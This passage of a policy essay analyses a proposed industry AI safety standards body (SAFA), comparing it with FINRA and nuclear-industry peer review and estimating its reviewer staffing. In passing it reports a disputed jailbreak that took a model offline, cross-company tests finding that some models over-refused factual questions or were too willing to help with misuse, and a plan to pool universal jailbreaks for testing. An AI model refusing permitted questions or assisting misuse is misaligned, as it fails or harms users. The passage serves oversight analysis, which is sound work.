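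The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, which would make it easier to train a model for them, so Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later. He also suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Most of this is risk assessment before release. For flaws that appear later, Hassabis writes only that developers would work with the body to address critical ones. He doesn't say who would test a fix, how quickly, or whether the model could stay on sale in the meantime, which were the questions in dispute over Fable 5.

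### How the plan lost its supervisor

Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. That proposal would have put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Kahn (2026) explains in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

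The federal version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). 李's Chinese summary of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to open opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

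Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a standards body before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name and a plan to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan, so the details may have changed since.

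SAFA would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary safety commitments require in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, alongside CAISI. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. How far SAFA resembles a neutral consortium will depend on that debate, because if it only writes standards and approves auditors, someone else will have to judge each flaw and fix.

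The people under discussion also raise questions of independence. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the field well, but Barnes could end up advising on the qualifications METR itself would have to meet, and Christiano has a role at one of the companies SAFA would cover. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists.

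SAFA had apparently not launched by early December. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The White House accord of September has moved faster. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises, but the six signatories have since set dates for carrying them out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If SAFA starts after that, the companies will already have chosen auditors who lack its qualifications,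 and SAFA may find it awkward to reject them.

### Support, and the demand for a legal veto

Hassabis's plan won unusual praise from competitors. Sam Altman called it thoughtful and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark endorsed it. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control. The July plan would bind nobody at first, which helps explain their agreement.

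Amodei wants a stronger body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration and describes a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block a release. In his June essay, which Coin Insider quotes, he proposed mandatory outside audits for models above a certain level of computing power. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

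He went further on 30 November in a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists his suggestions for Congress, including embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases. His main argument is that only a law can make every company comply. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

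Amodei's argument applies to SAFA. A company that doubts its next model will pass can refuse to submit it, and so avoid a delay that its rivals accept. A voluntary body could probably start work sooner than a new federal agency, and Hassabis hoped to have his running within months. But his plan assumed that the voluntary stage would lead to a legal requirement. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case but insisted on a precise timetable for the move to a legal requirement. SAFA has no government partner that could set such a timetable.

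Zuckerberg's opposition widens the gap in SAFA's coverage. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to their models later if they became capable enough. Meta did sign the White House accord, so Zuckerberg accepts an outside auditor that Meta hires itself. Without Meta, SAFA could still examine many of the most capable models, but its members could reasonably complain about rules that a large competitor doesn't follow.

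Other critics worry more about the companies that join. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the magazine *CIO* that self-regulation would inevitably produce conflicts of interest. Sacks, who had liked the July plan, dismissed Amodei's demands for new laws as regulatory capture, meaning that big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big companies, unlike small developers, can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier addresses part of this objection. But if members set the thresholds, they could draw them so that a promising competitor has to pay for reviews just before it catches up.

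The most constructive criticism comes from three policy specialists, two of whom held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and many top-rated securities collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, but not for defining what counts as safe. Non-profits and research institutions would conduct the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally.

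This division would stop a developer from influencing the pass mark through its fees. It would also require a large source of neutral funding, which none of the existing evaluators has found. Nguyen and colleagues add that the industry can supply funds and staff but cannot appoint its own neutral convener, which is roughly what SAFA's three founders are trying to do.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

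FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, settles disputes and monitors the markets for manipulation, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) summarises. Public representatives outnumber industry members on its board.

FINRA's power comes from federal law. Most brokerages that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends their business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that can shut a company out of a market therefore needs a public authority to check its decisions, and SAFA would not have one.

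Even with this supervision, FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting reported that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, and used public information alone to identify at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG works for law firms in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but others can check whether FINRA labelled any firms that year.

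This suggests that an independent majority on the board isn't enough to make a body strict, though it doesn't prove that a government agency would have done better. Nguyen and colleagues describe one reason, "composition drift," in which public members can acquire new interests over time and the board's priorities shift with them. An AI specialist on SAFA's board could easily join a developer, advise one or buy its shares.

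FINRA also has an easier job because its examiners can compare a broker's records with written rules, whereas no settled method exists for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. FINRA's findings are of little use to a foreign army, but a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to decide, before its first dangerous finding, what the public, the developer and the government may each see.

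### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a closer precedent for expert review by peers. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. All US nuclear operators belong to it and fund it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch the crew at work, examine equipment and interview employees. The team includes INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it tells the operator's chief executive and lets the heads of the other companies know how the plant compares. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit problems, but executives still have to face their peers when a plant is rated badly.

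A poor INPO rating can also raise an operator's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together. The operators share the losses if a badly run plant has an accident, so they have a financial interest in accurate ratings. AI developers have no mutual insurer of this kind, so a reviewer who is lenient about a competitor's safeguard does not directly lose money.

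INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but too little had changed. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a severe assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and concludes that peer pressure worked much better with the regulator's threat behind it.

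Nuclear plants became more reliable in the decades after 1979, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's plan | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Every US operator belongs | Voluntary review, later compulsory | Undecided, with Meta not expected at first |
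| Public authority behind it | SEC | NRC | A federal supervisor | None |
| Cost of a bad verdict | Fines or expulsion | Higher premiums, pressure from peers | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not set out |
| Who examines | Its own staff | Its own staff and people from other plants | The body, federal agencies and outside auditors | Outside organisations, perhaps also SAFA |
| Do members compete? | Yes | Little, when INPO began | Yes | Yes |

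Like both precedents, SAFA has the industry's money and expertise. Its members also share some of the fear that made the nuclear operators cooperate. The operators knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and the AI developers saw in June how quickly one disputed jailbreak could involve the government in everyone's releases. OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 partly to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, whereas a nuclear operator in 1979 typically sold electricity in its own region and lost no customers by helping a plant in another state.

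### How many reviews at once

Whether any such body could keep up depends on how many reviews it can run at once. Under Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, the average number of reviews under way equals the number of releases per month multiplied by the length of a review in months.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two of SAFA's three founders therefore made at least five releases that month. At five releases a month and 30 days per review, five reviews would be under way at any time. Google's models and those of later members would add to that number. September may have been busier than an average month, and a reviewer could save some work on models that share an underlying system, although it would still have to test their safeguards separately.

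The consortium would have to check safeguard updates as well as new models. Suppose the members keep ten models on sale and change the safeguards on each one once a month. If each check takes a week, about 2.3 checks (10 × 7/30) would be under way at a time. If each change needed a full 30-day review, ten would be under way, twice as many as for the new models. A consortium that promised to validate fixes would therefore need a separate, faster procedure for them. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a 30-day review of the repair would have kept the model offline longer than the dispute did.

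The number of staff is harder to estimate. Apollo Research assigned six people to one group of questions at OpenAI. If a full review took six people for each of three subjects (cyberattacks, biology and deception), it would need 18 people, and five reviews would need 90. Checks on safeguards, with six people each, would need about 14 more, for a total of roughly 104.

Even that assumes a steady flow of work, but Anthropic and OpenAI released three of the five September models on the same day. If releases arrived at random at an average rate of five a month, more than five 30-day reviews would be under way about 38% of the time. To keep up about 93% of the time, the body would need 144 people, enough for eight reviews at once, not counting anyone needed to check safeguards.

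| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of new models | 5 a month × 1 month | 5 at a time |
| Checks on safeguard updates | 10 a month × 7/30 of a month | About 2.3 at a time |
| Staff for an average month | 5 × 18 + 2.3 × 6 | About 104 |
| Staff with room for peaks | 8 × 18 + 2.3 × 6 | About 158 |

Among the public evaluators, UK AISI has said it has more than 100 technical staff, roughly the number SAFA would need in an average month. CAISI doesn't appear to publish a staff count. At $250,000 per specialist in pay and overheads, a modest figure for this field, the $10 million yearly budget that Associated Press reports would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

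At the same rate, 104 people would cost $26 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture alone plan to spend about 15 times as much on evaluation. The developers can easily afford the salaries, but specialists are scarce, so SAFA would probably have to hire some away from the outside testers it is meant to support.

The standards body could free staff for urgent fixes by automating routine tests and fully reviewing only models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. Somebody would have to decide which models are only minor updates, and a developer in a hurry would want its model classified as one.

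### Rivals as reviewers

INPO's members inspect each other, but the functions reported for SAFA don't include developers inspecting each other's systems. A shortage of independent specialists would still push SAFA towards borrowing its members' engineers, who know best how classifiers fail.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited form of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer many factual questions. Both companies were willing to criticise a competitor in public, but neither result kept a product off the market, and neither company had to show the other its internal systems.

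Trade secrets would be a bigger obstacle in a dispute over a fix. An engineer on loan from a competitor can't forget what she learned about a classifier when she returns to her old job. A long ban on related work would protect the secret, but few good engineers would volunteer under that condition.

Having so few members also encourages lenient reviews. If each review went to another member at random, a company in a three-member body would have a one in two chance of having its next model reviewed by the company it had just judged. With 50 members, the chance would be about 2%. Google and OpenAI could go easy on each other without a secret agreement, because each would know that the other could answer a harsh review with one of its own within weeks.

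Competitors may also judge one another too harshly. In the 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that switched off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped obtain an official letter from the society that cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's, and his company's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying them. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. SAFA would run the same risk if an engineer from one developer helped reject a competitor's safeguard.

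Antitrust law could also affect the slowdown that Hassabis mentions. When competitors agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, and a court might find the agreement illegal even if its purpose was safety. The Supreme Court gave brokers some protection in 1975, when it ruled that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that the SEC supervised. SAFA could not count on the same defence because it has lost its federal supervisor. It would face less legal risk if it published technical criteria and let each developer decide on its own releases, but then it could not stop a dangerous release.

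SAFA could use its members' expertise without letting them judge each other. Developers would submit their best attacks, and SAFA's own staff would run them against every member's model and rate the results. Competitors would never see the safeguards being tested, and they would have a commercial reason to submit strong attacks. But a member might hold back attacks that also worked on its own model, so SAFA would have to require members to hand over every universal jailbreak they know of. Embedded evaluators with access to internal test results could check that they had.
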